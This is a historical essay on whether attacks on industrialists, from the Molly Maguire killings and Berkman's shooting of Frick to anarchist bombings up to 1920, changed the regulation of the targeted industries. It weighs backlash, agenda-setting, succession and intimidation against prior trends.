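# Whether assassinations and attacks on industrialists changed the regulation of their industries

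## What counts as regulatory change, and how to tell whether an attack caused it

Since the nineteenth century, people with a grievance against an industry have sometimes attacked its owners, managers, workers or buildings. An anarchist shot the steel executive Henry Clay Frick during a labour dispute in 1892. Later targets include a newspaper's offices, animal laboratories, abortion clinics, the chief executive of an American health insurer and, in 2025 and 2026, artificial intelligence companies. Lawful movements often shared the attackers' grievances, and both they and their opponents had reason to ask how the violence affected the industry's regulation.

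After an attack on an industrialist, a legislature may restrict the industry, or it may instead act against the attackers and sometimes against people who merely agree with them. Firms may promise to behave differently without being legally required to, or nothing may happen. A law passed after an attack may also have another cause.

The killings of mine officials in the anthracite (hard coal) fields of eastern Pennsylvania almost certainly did not bring about the state's first mine safety law for the whole anthracite region, though the dates alone could easily suggest that they did. Assailants killed a number of officials there in the 1860s and 1870s, and the state hanged twenty Irishmen for killings that prosecutors blamed on a secret society, the Molly Maguires. Pennsylvania passed the law in 1870, between the two main bouts of killing.

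### Three kinds of change

*Industry regulation* means rules that restrict what the targeted industry itself may do, and the enforcement of those rules. The 1870 act, for example, gave mine operators four months to provide a second way out of their mines. Enforcement is included because it can change without a new law. After an anarchist murdered President William McKinley in 1901, his successor, Theodore Roosevelt, began to use an eleven-year-old antitrust statute against large mergers. *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy* (Baker, Frydman and Hilt, 2020) counts this among the most significant antitrust changes of the period, although Congress had passed no new law.

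A *protective law* shields the industry or punishes its attackers, and sometimes its peaceful opponents. In 1866 Pennsylvania allowed coal and iron companies to pay for their own police, who had the same powers as Philadelphia's policemen. Sixty years later, the state's attorney general reviewed the law in *Coal & Iron Police* (Woodruff, 1926) and noted repeated complaints throughout the period about the use of these police to harass striking miners.

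A *voluntary undertaking* is a change of conduct that firms promise without being legally required to make it. In 1879 the Philadelphia and Reading, a railway company with large coal interests, told its foremen to follow the mine inspectors' suggestions as well as the law (Harold Aurand, *From the Molly Maguires to the United Mine Workers*). Such an undertaking may improve conditions a good deal, but the firm can drop it at any time.

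### Four channels

An attack can affect policy by more than one route, and each route leaves different evidence.

*Backlash* is the channel in which an attack discredits a cause and leads to repression or protective laws. Good evidence of it is an official citing the attackers to justify force against people who had no part in the attack. During a strike in August 1877, special police in Scranton, most of them supplied by a local coal and iron company, fired into a crowd, killing six people and wounding 54. According to Aurand, the legislature later praised the police and cited the many Molly Maguires who had supposedly gathered near the city.

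In *agenda-setting*, by contrast, the attack draws official attention to the grievance behind it. Evidence of this would be an inquiry, hearing or bill that, soon after the attack, took up a grievance officials had been neglecting, along with some sign that the attack moved them to act. Headlines about the crime would not be enough on their own.

*Succession* requires a victim who held power over policy. The killing changes policy because the replacement holds different views, and the attacker's aims hardly matter. The evidence is a policy shift when the successor takes over, views that were already known to differ, and little other change in the government. The McKinley case comes close to this ideal because, as Baker and colleagues point out, Congress, the courts and even the attorney general stayed the same.

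*Intimidation* makes people or firms withdraw from an activity out of fear, without any official having to act or the law changing. Superintendents and foremen in the coal fields received anonymous threats known as "coffin notices". Managers elsewhere in the United States received similar letters, but Aurand writes that only in the Schuylkill and Lehigh coal regions did popular belief in the Molly Maguires make them truly frightening. Showing that the threats changed how the industry operated would also require evidence that foremen resigned or mines closed because of them.

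One attack may act through several of these channels at once, with opposing results. In a single session, a legislature can set up an inquiry into working conditions and lengthen prison sentences for strikers.

### Separating cause from sequence

An attack caused a law if, without the attack, the law would have come later, in a weaker form, or never. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the attack, so the nearest substitute is the *prior trend*, the direction policy was already heading. If a bill had passed one chamber in March and somebody shot a factory owner in April, its passage in May is weak evidence that the shooting caused the law.

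Strikes, disasters and elections tend to occur in the same troubled years as political violence, and they could also explain a change in regulation. Pennsylvania hanged ten of the alleged Molly Maguires on a single day in June 1877, and in the sessions that followed the legislature made two small additions to the mine safety law. But a wave of railway and coal strikes began that July, and Aurand links the legislature's new receptiveness to the organising drive that the strikes set off among the miners.

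Causation may also run the other way. Supporters of a losing political movement can turn to violence because they have run out of other means, and when a movement is winning, somebody can attack to hurry or stop it. The attack then looks like the reason for a defeat or victory that was already under way. People also remember the attacks that seemed to change something, so famous cases are an unrepresentative sample.

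Five questions help to sort out any particular case:

1. What was the prior trend?
2. What changed, and when?
3. Did lawmakers cite the attack?
4. Whom did the change bind?
5. Did it last?

The answer to the third question can mislead. Lawmakers may cite an attack to speed up a bill they had wanted for years, or keep quiet about an attack that did move them so as not to appear to reward it. Their statements are stronger evidence when the law's contents fit the event, because a law that corrects the exact failing an event exposed was probably influenced by it.

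### The Molly Maguires and the Avondale fire

The facts of the killings are hard to establish. According to *Ten things to understand about the Molly Maguires* (Kenny 2013), the courts convicted the twenty men of killing as many as sixteen mine owners, superintendents, bosses and workers. The first wave of violence, in the 1860s, combined resistance to the Civil War draft with early attempts at labour organising. The second came in 1875, and six of the sixteen killings took place that summer. Historians still dispute whether the Molly Maguires existed as an organisation in Pennsylvania. The prosecution relied largely on an undercover detective paid by Franklin Gowen, a railway president who also appeared as a prosecutor. Most of the other prosecuting lawyers worked for railways and mining companies. Kenny thinks John Kehoe, the supposed ringleader, was almost certainly innocent of the murder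 for which he was hanged.

Mine safety reform had a separate history and was under way before 1870. The miners' union, the Workingmen's Benevolent Association, sent lobbyists to the state capital and in April 1869 obtained a safety act for Schuylkill County. According to Aurand, the act required mechanical or furnace ventilation, a daily examination of each mine and a state inspector with the right to enter. It did not apply in neighbouring Luzerne County or require a second exit.

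On 6 September 1869, sparks from the ventilating furnace set fire to the coal breaker at the Avondale Colliery in Luzerne County. The company had built the breaker, a wooden building where workers broke and sorted coal, directly over the only shaft. The fire killed 108 men and boys underground and two men who went in to rescue them (Crowell 2018, *Pennsylvania's Avondale coal mine fire kills 110, igniting reform*). The union sent a committee with a member from each county organisation to demand a stronger law, and the legislature passed one the following year.

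The provisions of the 1870 act closely match the circumstances of the fire. The act covered every anthracite mine in the state, including those in Luzerne County, which had previously been outside the rules. It required a second outlet and allowed a court to stop work at a mine that lacked one. Operators also had to give inspectors accurate maps. The governor had asked for such a law in his annual message, in a passage that described the Avondale deaths at length and called for more than one way in and out of every mine.

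No comparable evidence ties the act to the killings. The second wave came five years too late to have caused it. Some of the first-wave killings had little to do with safety. For example, Aurand reports that a mob killed the mine operator George Smith in 1863, apparently because he had given a draft officer a list of his employees. The killings could have influenced the act indirectly. The head of the operators' trade association told a state senate committee that the union prevented crime by controlling "a very bad element", and a legislator who believed that had a reason to keep the union content. This is conjecture, and the lobbying and the fire explain the act without it.

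The violence of the 1860s did help to produce new policing. By March 1867 a Pottsville newspaper had counted 52 murders in Schuylkill County since 1863. That spring the legislature created a new criminal court for Schuylkill and two neighbouring counties, and authorised a special police force of up to a hundred men. Supporters of the bills explicitly cited the murders and robberies in arguing for them. The violence is less certain as a cause of the company police of 1866. They arrived in the same years of disorder, but Woodruff traces the arrangement to an 1865 act that had already allowed railways to have their own police, so part of the explanation is an existing trend towards private policing.

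The miners' victory looks smaller on the remaining two questions, whom the law bound and whether it lasted. The 1870 act bound the operators, and a court readily upheld it when one of them challenged it. Yet in 1872 a Luzerne County court declined to close a mine with a single opening, because the mine was a tunnel and the act referred to slopes and shafts. One inspector complained that his case had waited a year and a half for trial. ExplorePAHistory's *Labor Strikes and Mine Disasters* describes the act as widely ignored and of little effect. Aurand calls the revised code of 1885 a model piece of legislation, but he too finds that the accident rate kept rising. The company police lasted until 1931.

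The killings of 1875 raise the problem of reverse causation. Progress on mine safety slowed in the years around them, and the miners obtained only two minor amendments to the 1870 act in six years. The union was already failing, and its decline explains much of both the renewed killing and the stalled reform. Violence had declined while the union was strong, as the state mine inspector and the operators both acknowledged, and rose again as it weakened. The undercover detective, James McParlan, reported to his employers that "there was very little killing a doing whilst [the] Union stood". The timing does not fit perfectly, since Aurand places a burst of beatings and fires in November 1874, a month before the strike that finished the union. Backlash also played a part, as Gowen used the trials to associate organised labour in general with terrorism.

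### Event studies

Most cases allow nothing more exact than this sort of dated comparison. Where somebody records an outcome every day, economists can sometimes do better with an *event study*, which estimates an event's effect from the change in an outcome around its date. The outcome is usually a share price. The researcher works out how a share normally moves with the rest of the market, uses that relation to predict its return on the day of the event, and subtracts:

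abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a company's shares fall 5 per cent on a day when the market's movement implies a 2 per cent fall, the abnormal return is −3 percentage points. Any single firm may have had bad news of its own that day, so researchers average over many firms. To learn about regulation in particular, they compare firms that a new policy would hurt with firms it would not affect.

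The method works best when the event is a surprise. Investors usually anticipate an election result, so prices reflect much of it before the vote. Baker and colleagues chose the McKinley assassination partly because it replaced one president with a very different one without warning. They still had to deal with a rival explanation, that investors feared unrest rather than Roosevelt. McKinley seemed to be recovering for some days, then suddenly worsened. Share prices rose and fell with the news of his health long after they should have absorbed the shock of the shooting itself, which weakens that explanation.

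Share price movements after an attack on a company executive are harder to interpret. The firm's shares may fall because investors expect regulation, because the company has lost an able manager, or because they fear another attack. Comparing the firm with its rivals helps only partly, since the rivals may face the same threats. Share prices also reflect what investors expect a government to do, which may differ from what it actually does. An event study of coal shares in September 1869, if enough of them had traded, could have captured investors' guesses about a safety law, but it could not have shown that a court would later exempt tunnels.

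## The shooting of Henry Clay Frick during the Homestead strike, 1892

On July 6, 1892, workers whom Carnegie Steel had locked out of its mill at Homestead, near Pittsburgh, fought a gun battle with the company's hired guards. On July 23, Alexander Berkman, a New York anarchist with no connection to the steel industry, shot and wounded the company's chairman, Henry Clay Frick. Congress and a number of states then acted against hired guards, and the workers lost the strike. Much of what decided the strike had happened before Berkman's attack, although popular accounts often blame him for the defeat.

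### The lockout and the battle

The Amalgamated Association of Iron and Steel Workers, a union of skilled men, represented about 800 of the mill's 3,800 workers. In 1889 its members and their neighbours had driven off a trainload of strikebreakers and faced down 125 sheriff's deputies, and the company signed a three-year contract. The union accepted lower pay but gained a large say in how the mill ran, which Frick and the main owner, Andrew Carnegie, wanted to take back. In April 1892, during talks, Carnegie wrote to Frick that the works would have to be non-union once the contract expired.

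Frick proposed a 22 per cent wage cut, set a deadline, and at the end of June locked the workers out of the mill, which had a new fence topped with barbed wire. He hired 300 men from the Pinkerton National Detective Agency, which supplied companies with armed guards during strikes. The guards came up the river on barges before dawn on 6 July, and strikers and townspeople met them at the bank. Witnesses disagreed about who fired first. By evening the guards had surrendered, and the crowd beat many of them as they walked through the town. ExplorePAHistory's *Great Battle of Homestead* puts the deaths at 12, though other counts differ.

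The governor then sent the state militia. More than 4,000 soldiers surrounded the mill on the morning of 12 July, and company officials were back at their desks within about an hour. Strikebreakers arrived the next day and relit the furnaces on the 15th. On 18 July the authorities put Homestead under martial law and charged sixteen strike leaders with conspiracy, riot and murder. Berkman attacked Frick five days later.

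### Congress, the states and the hired guards

Some members of Congress had been trying to act against the Pinkertons since the winter. Thomas Watson, a Georgia congressman from the new People's Party, introduced a resolution for a general investigation in January 1892 and a bill to outlaw such forces in February. The House Judiciary Committee delayed both. When the House eventually made the committee take up the resolution, it narrowed the inquiry to companies that carried interstate trade or the mails, which excluded steel mills.

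On 7 July, the day after the battle, the committee asked the House to extend the inquiry to Homestead. *The Pinkerton Investigation* (1892), printed by Watson's party newspaper, records the debate. Watson complained that the committee had twice cut him off after about fifteen minutes, yet had accepted the new resolution at once, without asking its sponsor for evidence. William Oates of Alabama, who presented the resolution for the committee, answered that Watson had never given the committee anything substantial to act on. Watson had an obvious interest in presenting himself as the man Congress had ignored, and he also blamed the haste on the coming presidential election. Still, Oates himself described the resolution as enlarging an inquiry already under way, so both men's accounts suggest that the battle sped up an existing trend.

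The shooting cannot have started this process. The House Judiciary Committee's *Employment of Pinkerton Detectives* (1893) records hearings on 12 to 14 July and 29 July, so the first three days of testimony came more than a week before Berkman's attack. The Senate also investigated, and a select committee presented its findings in the *Report of Mr. Gallinger, from the Select Committee* in February 1893. Neither inquiry was as broad as that of the federal commission on labour conflict that Congress set up two decades later.

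The resulting federal law was far weaker than the one Watson had proposed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reviewed its history in *United States of America ex rel. Weinberger v. Equifax* (1977) and found that Congress had wanted to ban private forces of this kind, but concluded that it lacked the power and looked to the states instead. Representative O'Neill of Missouri offered a two-part amendment to a spending bill in the summer of 1892. The first part barred the government from employing Pinkertons itself. The second barred it from contracting with any firm that used them as armed guards, which could have hurt Carnegie Steel, since Homestead made armour plate for the Navy. The Senate thought the contracting ban too broad, and the conference committee removed it.

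The Anti-Pinkerton Act became law on 5 August 1892, and Congress made it permanent in March 1893. It survives as a single sentence in the U.S. Code (2010), which forbids the federal government and the District of Columbia to employ anyone who works for the Pinkerton agency or a similar organisation. It has never stopped steel companies from hiring guards. The Fifth Circuit narrowed the Act by holding that "similar" covered only organisations offering quasi-military forces for hire. In 2006 Congress's auditors ruled that the Army could seek contractors for armed convoy escorts in Iraq without breaking it, according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2006).

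The states did more. HISTORY.com's *Homestead Strike* credits the battle with helping to turn opinion against hired guards and reports that 26 states outlawed their use in labour disputes in the following years. Some states had acted earlier. Wyoming's constitution, in force since 1890, prohibited anyone from bringing in an outside armed force to suppress disorder unless the state government asked for it. The battle therefore probably spread and sped up a reform that had begun in the West.

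Sources disagree about when Pennsylvania banned the importing of armed guards. ExplorePAHistory describes the ban as a response to the battle, but Berkman insisted that the state had such a law before 1892 and that Frick broke it. He made the claim seventeen years later in a polemic, *The Pennsylvania Constabulary and the McKees Rocks Strike* (Berkman 1909), so it needs to be checked against the statutes. Either way, the ban left a large gap, because companies could still pay for coal and iron police.

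These state laws regulated industry, but they dealt only with the guards. The strike was over wages and the union's place in the mill, and no legislature gave the strikers anything on either issue.

### Whether Berkman's attack lost the strike

Berkman had come to the United States from Russia a few years earlier and worked for an anarchist newspaper. He acted on the doctrine of propaganda of the deed, which held that violent acts would rouse the masses to revolt. Emma Goldman, his companion and fellow plotter, recalled in a memoir excerpt, *I Will Kill Frick*, that they had followed the dispute through news from Pittsburgh. The strikers had no part in the plan. Berkman received a 22-year prison sentence and served 14 years.

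People of very different politics have long believed that Berkman ruined the strike. The best-known statement of this view comes from Hugh O'Donnell, the chair of the strike committee, who later wrote that Berkman's bullet "went straight through the heart of the Homestead strike". Macmillan's *The American Promise*, a widely used American history textbook, quotes him and says that public opinion turned against the workers after the attack. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) describes a dramatic swing in opinion that helped bring about the strike's collapse. *The Man Who Shot Frick*, in the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate, concedes that the attack worked against the people Berkman meant to help.

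By contrast, according to ExplorePAHistory's caption to a contemporary picture, *Alexander Berkmann Pointing a Gun at Henry Frick*, the attack drew attention to anarchism but had "little if any impact on Homestead".

The fullest early account, the journalist Arthur Burgoyne's 1893 history of the strike, supports parts of both views. Its chapter on the attack appears online as Contextus' *FRICK is shot!*. Burgoyne had no doubt that the shooting "served to hasten the defeat". He reported that the Pittsburgh newspapers all sympathized with Frick, and that Frick's composure won him admirers among people who had condemned him. Workers in Homestead expressed regret and feared that the attack would damage their cause. But Burgoyne wrote that people also softened towards Frick because his wife had nearly died after giving birth during the crisis and the baby had lived only a few days.

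The shooting certainly caused some backlash in the press. Although the Amalgamated and the American Federation of Labor, the main national body of craft unions, both denounced Berkman, *Berkman Shoots Frick* (The Nation 1892), in the New York weekly, held the strike's leaders "morally responsible" for the crime because of the battle with the guards. It found no reason to think that the Homestead men had any direct connection with the shooting. It is unclear how many readers this persuaded. *Pinkerton's Men*, in the same magazine, defended companies' use of hired guards and compared labour's conduct with that of the Molly Maguires, so the magazine's editors were hardly former supporters of the strike.

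Opinion had also begun to turn against the strikers before 23 July, because the crowd's treatment of the captured guards had shocked the press. The shooting did not bring everyone over to Frick's side. When news of it reached the militia camp, a young soldier named W. L. Iams called for three cheers for the attacker. His officers hung him by the thumbs until he fainted, shaved half his head and drummed him out. Burgoyne records that within a day the case was a national cause and that most people sided with Iams. They were mainly angry about the punishment, but their readiness to make a hero of him suggests that the public had not wholly gone over to the employer.

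The shooting did not change the company's position. Carnegie had decided in April that the mill would be non-union. In PBS's version of his statement, Frick said right after the shooting that whether or not he died, "the Company will pursue the same policy, and it will win". He was back at the office in two weeks, and the company's secretary kept filing charges against strikers while he recovered. In early August, 67 steelworkers asked a court to set up an arbitration tribunal, and the secretary replied that recognition of the union was not open to arbitration. There is no sign that Frick had been about to compromise before he was shot. If he had been, the attack might have prevented a settlement.

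The strikers' behaviour is even harder to reconcile with the claim that Berkman's attack broke the strike. If it had broken their will, desertions should have risen in late July or August. Yet Burgoyne, only a few pages after blaming Berkman for hastening the defeat, writes that desertions in August were "few and far between" and that strikers at mass meetings were still confident of winning. Large numbers crossed the picket line only later, as money ran short and the mill kept running without them. On 12 August the company announced that 1,700 men were at work and production was back at full capacity. The union was paying about $10,000 a week in relief to 1,600 strikers. In September the American Federation of Labor refused to call a boycott of Carnegie products. The militia left on 13 October, and on 20 November the remaining members voted by 101 to 91 to return to work.

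The comparison with 1889 also suggests that the militia caused the union's defeat. In 1889 the strikers kept strikebreakers out of the mill, and the company had to deal with the union. In 1892 they beat a much larger private force but could not stop several thousand soldiers. The union lost its main means of pressure when the furnaces were relit under the troops' protection, eight days before the shooting.

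Berkman may still have made a bad position somewhat worse. O'Donnell had been looking for a political way out. On 16 July the union appealed to Whitelaw Reid, the Republican candidate for vice president, who warned Frick that the strike was hurting the party's ticket and asked him to reopen talks, but Frick refused. Politicians would have found it harder to press a man an attacker had just wounded, and some supporters may have stopped sending money. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody has shown that either effect changed the result. O'Donnell's verdict also deserves some caution, because the strikers removed him as chairman after he proposed returning to work at the lower wages, and blaming Berkman gave him a convenient explanation for a defeat under his leadership.

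The shooting seems to have had no effect on regulation in either direction. The Fifth Circuit traced the Anti-Pinkerton Act to the July battle without mentioning Berkman. Sympathy for Frick did not stop the act, whose first version became law thirteen days after he was shot. The attack also did not produce a notable protective law. Prosecutors had charged the strike's leaders before the shooting, and they prosecuted Berkman under ordinary criminal law.

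### Steelworkers after the strike

The union never recovered from its defeat at Homestead. Its membership fell from more than 24,000 in 1891 to about 8,000 by 1895. Steel companies blacklisted the Homestead leaders, as Macmillan's *The Homestead Lockout* notes, and by 1900 no steel plant in Pennsylvania had a union contract. A depression that began in 1893, a sharp fall in steel prices, and other employers' demands for cuts like those at Homestead also contributed to the decline. According to ExplorePAHistory, the region's steelworkers remained unorganised for forty years, through a failed national strike in 1919 and into the 1930s.

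With the union gone, according to HISTORY.com, Carnegie cut wages throughout the works, lengthened the working day to twelve hours and eliminated hundreds of jobs. The longer day too continued an existing policy, as he had already restored it at another of his mills, Edgar Thomson, after winning a lockout in 1888. The successor company, U.S. Steel, abandoned the twelve-hour day only in 1923, under pressure from President Warren Harding.

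Some employers elsewhere in Pennsylvania drew a different lesson and tried to keep unions out by treating workers better. ExplorePAHistory gives the example of the Apollo Iron and Steel Works, which built a model town called Vandergrift in 1895. Such schemes were voluntary and meant partly to make a union seem unnecessary.

### The Haymarket bomb and the eight-hour day

The argument that violence caused a damaging backlash is stronger for a bombing in Chicago six years earlier. On 1 May 1886 some 300,000 workers across the United States struck or marched for an eight-hour day. Two days later Chicago police shot at strikers outside a factory, killing at least two. On 4 May, as police moved to break up a protest meeting near Haymarket Square, somebody threw a bomb into their ranks. Seven policemen died, and police gunfire killed several people in the crowd. The victims were mainly police, not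 industrialists, and nobody has identified the bomber.

A jury convicted eight anarchists, although prosecutors never showed that any of them had thrown the bomb. The state hanged four, and another killed himself in his cell. In 1893 a new governor pardoned the remaining three and condemned the trial as unfair.

Two of the men hanged for the 1886 Haymarket bombing, Albert Parsons and August Spies, had been prominent in Chicago's eight-hour campaign. This gave opponents a much closer link to the movement than anyone could find between Berkman and the steelworkers. The bomb also exploded near the campaign's height, while employers were still deciding whether to give way. Police raided meeting halls and newspaper offices in the following weeks. The Knights of Labor, then the largest American labour organisation, lost more than 200,000 members within months, even though its leaders had condemned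 the bombing. In the autumn Chicago's meatpackers, who had granted an eight-hour day in May, went back to ten hours and defeated the strike that followed. In 1887 Illinois passed a conspiracy law that could hold speakers responsible for violence by others. This was a clear example of protective law, but the state repealed it in 1891.

Even here, the bomb was only one cause of the setback. The Knights had just lost a long strike on the south-western railways, and their leaders had never fully supported the May walkout. In some places the setback was temporary. The American Federation of Labor revived the campaign for May 1890, when carpenters won the eight-hour day in several cities. Illinois itself limited women's factory work to eight hours a day in 1893, but the state's supreme court struck down the limit two years later, ruling that it interfered with freedom of contract.

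## Anarchist bombings and assassinations and the laws that followed, 1878–1920

Berkman acted on a doctrine called propaganda of the deed, which Italian, Swiss and French anarchists developed in the late 1870s. At first a "deed" usually meant a small uprising. In 1877 a band of Italian anarchists occupied two mountain villages near Benevento and burned the tax and property records to show the peasants what a revolution would look like. In July 1881, four months after Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II, an international congress in London endorsed the strategy, and people came to associate it mainly with bombings and assassinations.

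Its advocates expected attacks to show workers that their rulers and employers were vulnerable, and to provoke harsh government repression that would anger more people and bring the revolution closer. Governments did respond with repression, but the revolution these advocates expected did not follow.

Some leading anarchists had doubts about such attacks from the start. Peter Kropotkin, the movement's best-known theorist, argued in 1881 that a revolution would need many acts of revolt, collective as well as individual. By the early 1890s he was writing that a few kilos of explosives could not destroy an order built on centuries of history. Fernand Pelloutier, who ran the federation of French labour exchanges, wrote in 1895 that many workers were tired of parliamentary socialism but avoided anarchism because they thought it meant dynamite. He told anarchists to join the unions instead. Émile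 Pouget, an anarchist journalist who fled to London in 1894, came to a similar view after seeing the size of the British unions. The result was anarcho-syndicalism, which relied on unions and the general strike.

*The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. Between 1894 and 1912 anarchists or former anarchists assassinated seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers, one of them in Russia. Few of the victims were industrialists, so most of these attacks can show only how governments treated anarchism.

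### Germany and France, 1878–1894

The pattern of attacks followed by new laws began in Germany, before it had much of an anarchist movement. In May 1878 a man shot at Kaiser Wilhelm I and missed. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, proposed a ban on socialist organisations, but the Reichstag rejected it. In June another man shot and badly wounded the Kaiser. Bismarck called an election, and in October the new Reichstag passed the Anti-Socialist Law, which banned socialist associations, meetings and newspapers. The Social Democrats had organised neither attack. The attacks clearly mattered, because the Reichstag passed a ban it had rejected before the second one.

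In the mid-1880s Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium passed laws against the criminal use of explosives, partly in response to Irish and Russian revolutionaries. France went much further after the anarchist Auguste Vaillant threw a bomb into the Chamber of Deputies on 9 December 1893. *Les Lois Scélérates de 1893-1894* (Pressensé, Un Juriste and Pouget, 1899), a pamphlet whose title means "the villainous laws", is the fullest hostile account of what followed. One contributor used a pen name meaning "a jurist", and Pouget was one of the people the laws were aimed at, but the dates and votes the pamphlet gives come from the parliamentary record.

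Two days after the bomb, the government asked the Chamber to change the press law at once. French law already punished direct incitement to crime. The bill also punished praise of a crime and let judges order seizures and arrests before trial. Deputies had heard the text read out but had no printed copy. They refused a half-hour break to study it, debated it for about half an hour and passed it by 413 to 63. The Senate approved it unanimously the next day.

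The law on criminal associations followed on 18 December. It criminalised taking part in an "understanding" (*entente*) to attack people or property, even if nobody had begun the attack. The penalties were forced labour and *relegation*, or transportation to a penal colony for life. Several deputies objected that a letter or a chance conversation might count as an understanding. The committee's spokesman replied that the committee had deliberately chosen a vague word to reach loose and temporary groups. The Chamber spent about 45 minutes on the bill.

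On 24 June 1894 an Italian anarchist killed the French president, Sadi Carnot. The government then proposed a law against anarchist propaganda by any means, including private conversation. The first draft would also have taken many ordinary political press offences away from juries. Deputies limited that provision to anarchist propaganda but rejected an amendment to protect private letters and remarks made at home. The law of 28 July sent anarchist propaganda cases to magistrates without a jury, allowed courts to ban newspaper reports of trials, and permitted relegation (transportation to a penal colony) for some repeat offenders.

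The London Spectator's *The French Anarchy Legislation* (1894) defended the bill. It admitted that the wording was vague but argued that innocent people were "very unlikely" to do anything that looked like anarchist propaganda. Pressensé and colleagues reported that courts had punished people for attending family parties, listening to a police agent's speech and singing a revolutionary song, and had sentenced eleven people to relegation. Juries were more sceptical. In August 1894 prosecutors tried thirty people in Paris, mixing writers and theorists with burglars, to prove that an anarchist criminal association existed. The jury acquitted all the writers and convicted only a few defendants, for theft.

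During the debate on the July law, the socialist leader Jean Jaurès moved that any public man who had taken bribes or promoted dubious financial companies should count as guilty of anarchist propaganda. The company building the Panama Canal had collapsed in 1889, ruining many small investors, and it later emerged that the company had bribed deputies. Jaurès argued that the Panama swindlers were the real parents of anarchism. The Spectator called his amendment a parody of the bill, but the amendment lost by only 264 votes to 222. The whole bill passed the next day by 268 to 163.

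The assassination had, in a sense, set the agenda by giving Jaurès an occasion to raise a grievance against financiers. But the scandal had been public since 1892, and some deputies probably voted for the amendment to embarrass the ministry. Even if the amendment had passed, it would have punished corrupt politicians without changing how companies raised money.

### Rome, New York, Washington and St Petersburg, 1898–1904

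In September 1898 an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland. In response, Italy invited the governments of Europe to a secret conference in Rome that November and December. Every European state except Britain signed the final protocol, according to *The Rise and Fall of the ‘Social Crime’ in Legal Theory* (Jensen 2018). The protocol defined an anarchist act as one meant to destroy "all social organization" by violent means, and it called for new laws and for common rules on extradition and expulsion.

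The protocol depended on each government to carry it out, and much of it had no effect. But it encouraged states to stop treating the murder of a head of state as a political crime, for which a suspect could escape extradition. Police chiefs also met privately at the conference and agreed to exchange information. Anti-anarchist bills failed in Italy and Austria. Some Italian jurists meanwhile stretched the idea of a crime against society to include violent or coercive strikes.

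After an anarchist killed US President McKinley in September 1901, New York and Congress passed laws that were separate from Roosevelt's antitrust policy and put no duties on companies. New York's criminal anarchy law of April 1902 made it a crime to advocate overthrowing organised government by force or assassination. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *New York Criminal Anarchy Law Signed*, it became a model for other states, and by the early 1920s thirty had a broadly similar law.

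New York passed its own law because of an assassination but hardly used it at first. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Gitlow Case* finds only one minor prosecution before 1919. The state then used the law against Benjamin Gitlow, a left-wing socialist who had arranged the printing of 16,000 copies of a manifesto calling for revolutionary mass strikes. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1925, although the judgment on FindLaw notes that there was no evidence the manifesto had any effect. Justices Holmes and Brandeis dissented.

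The federal Immigration Act of March 1903 barred foreign anarchists from entering the country and provided for their deportation if they got in. SUNY Ulster's *Summary of Immigration Laws, 1875-1918* describes it as the first American measure to exclude foreigners for their opinions. Immigration officers soon used this law, too, against a labour activist. In October 1903 they arrested John Turner, an English trade unionist, after he gave a lecture in New York looking forward to a general strike. Nobody accused him of violence. The Supreme Court's 1904 decision (available on FindLaw) allowed his deportation and added that Congress could exclude even anarchists who were merely "political philosophers, innocent of evil intent".

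American legislators had been more hesitant than the French. Noonan (2019) argues in *Anarchist Terrorism and American National Security, 1881-1903* that many Americans feared an overreaction more than they feared the anarchists, and notes that neither the United States nor Britain copied the continental system of press controls.

Germany and Russia pressed for a stronger international agreement, and ten states signed the secret St Petersburg protocol in March 1904. It set procedures for expelling anarchists, asked each country to create a central anti-anarchist office and regularised contact between police forces. Spain and Portugal joined within months. Italy, the United States, France and Britain refused to sign, even though anarchists had recently killed Italy's king and the American president. Italy did not want other countries to send thousands of Italian anarchists home. The United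 States had no national police force to carry out the agreement, and the Senate could not ratify a secret treaty without making it public.

Jensen thinks that better police intelligence prevented some attacks, especially in Italy, but he found no specific plot that the Rome or St Petersburg agreements stopped.

### The raids and deportations of 1919–20

At the end of April 1919 somebody posted thirty bombs to prominent Americans. Most of the targets were politicians and officials, but they also included the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. On 2 June bombs exploded in seven cities, one of them at the Washington home of the attorney general, A. Mitchell Palmer. Historians generally attribute the campaign to followers of Luigi Galleani, an Italian anarchist living in Massachusetts.

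Palmer set up a new intelligence division in the Justice Department, and in November his agents raided the offices of the Union of Russian Workers. In December the government deported 249 people, including Berkman and Goldman, to Soviet Russia on a single ship. In January 1920 agents arrested several thousand suspected communists in more than thirty cities. Most of the people arrested in the raids had no known connection with the bombs. The raids affected foreigners most, because the government could deport them without a criminal trial.

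The bombs gave Palmer a reason to act and helped him get money from Congress, but the crackdown had started before them. During the war Congress passed laws against disloyal speech, and in October 1918 it widened the 1903 act to cover foreigners who merely belonged to revolutionary organisations. In March 1919, a month before the first parcel bombs, New York set up the committee that investigated Gitlow's circle. The Russian Revolution and a wave of strikes had also alarmed officials, and would probably have led to some deportations even without the bombings.

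The campaign also faded quickly. The Labor Department had the final say on deportations, and Louis Post, an official there, cancelled most of the January warrants for lack of evidence or fair procedure. The government deported fewer than 600 people in all. Palmer wanted a peacetime sedition law as well, but Congress did not pass one until 1940. The official response did not restrict the banks or companies whose owners had been on the parcel list.

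### The Wall Street bombing and financial regulation

On 16 September 1920 a bomb exploded in Wall Street outside the headquarters of J. P. Morgan & Co., then the most powerful bank in the United States. Jensen puts the toll at 33 dead and more than 200 injured, and later counts are somewhat higher. Most of the victims were clerks, messengers and passers-by. Several historians suspect Mario Buda, one of Galleani's followers, but prosecutors never charged anyone. If attacking an industry's symbolic centre made legislators examine its conduct, they should have examined banking after this bombing. Many Americans already distrusted the big banks, and only seven years earlier a congressional inquiry had accused Morgan and a few other firms of controlling the country's credit.

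No federal law on banks or securities followed the bombing. Investigators looked for the bombers, and newspapers treated the Stock Exchange's reopening the next morning as an act of defiance.

One state law, New York's Martin Act of 1921, followed the bombing, but there is no good reason to credit the bombing for it. The act gave the state's attorney general power to investigate fraud in the sale of securities. Kansas had begun to regulate such sales in 1911, and most states had followed by 1920, so New York was late to an existing trend. Swindlers had also been persuading people to exchange their wartime government bonds for worthless shares. The act dealt with that kind of fraud, and nothing in it concerned the security of banks or the anarchists' complaint about capitalism.

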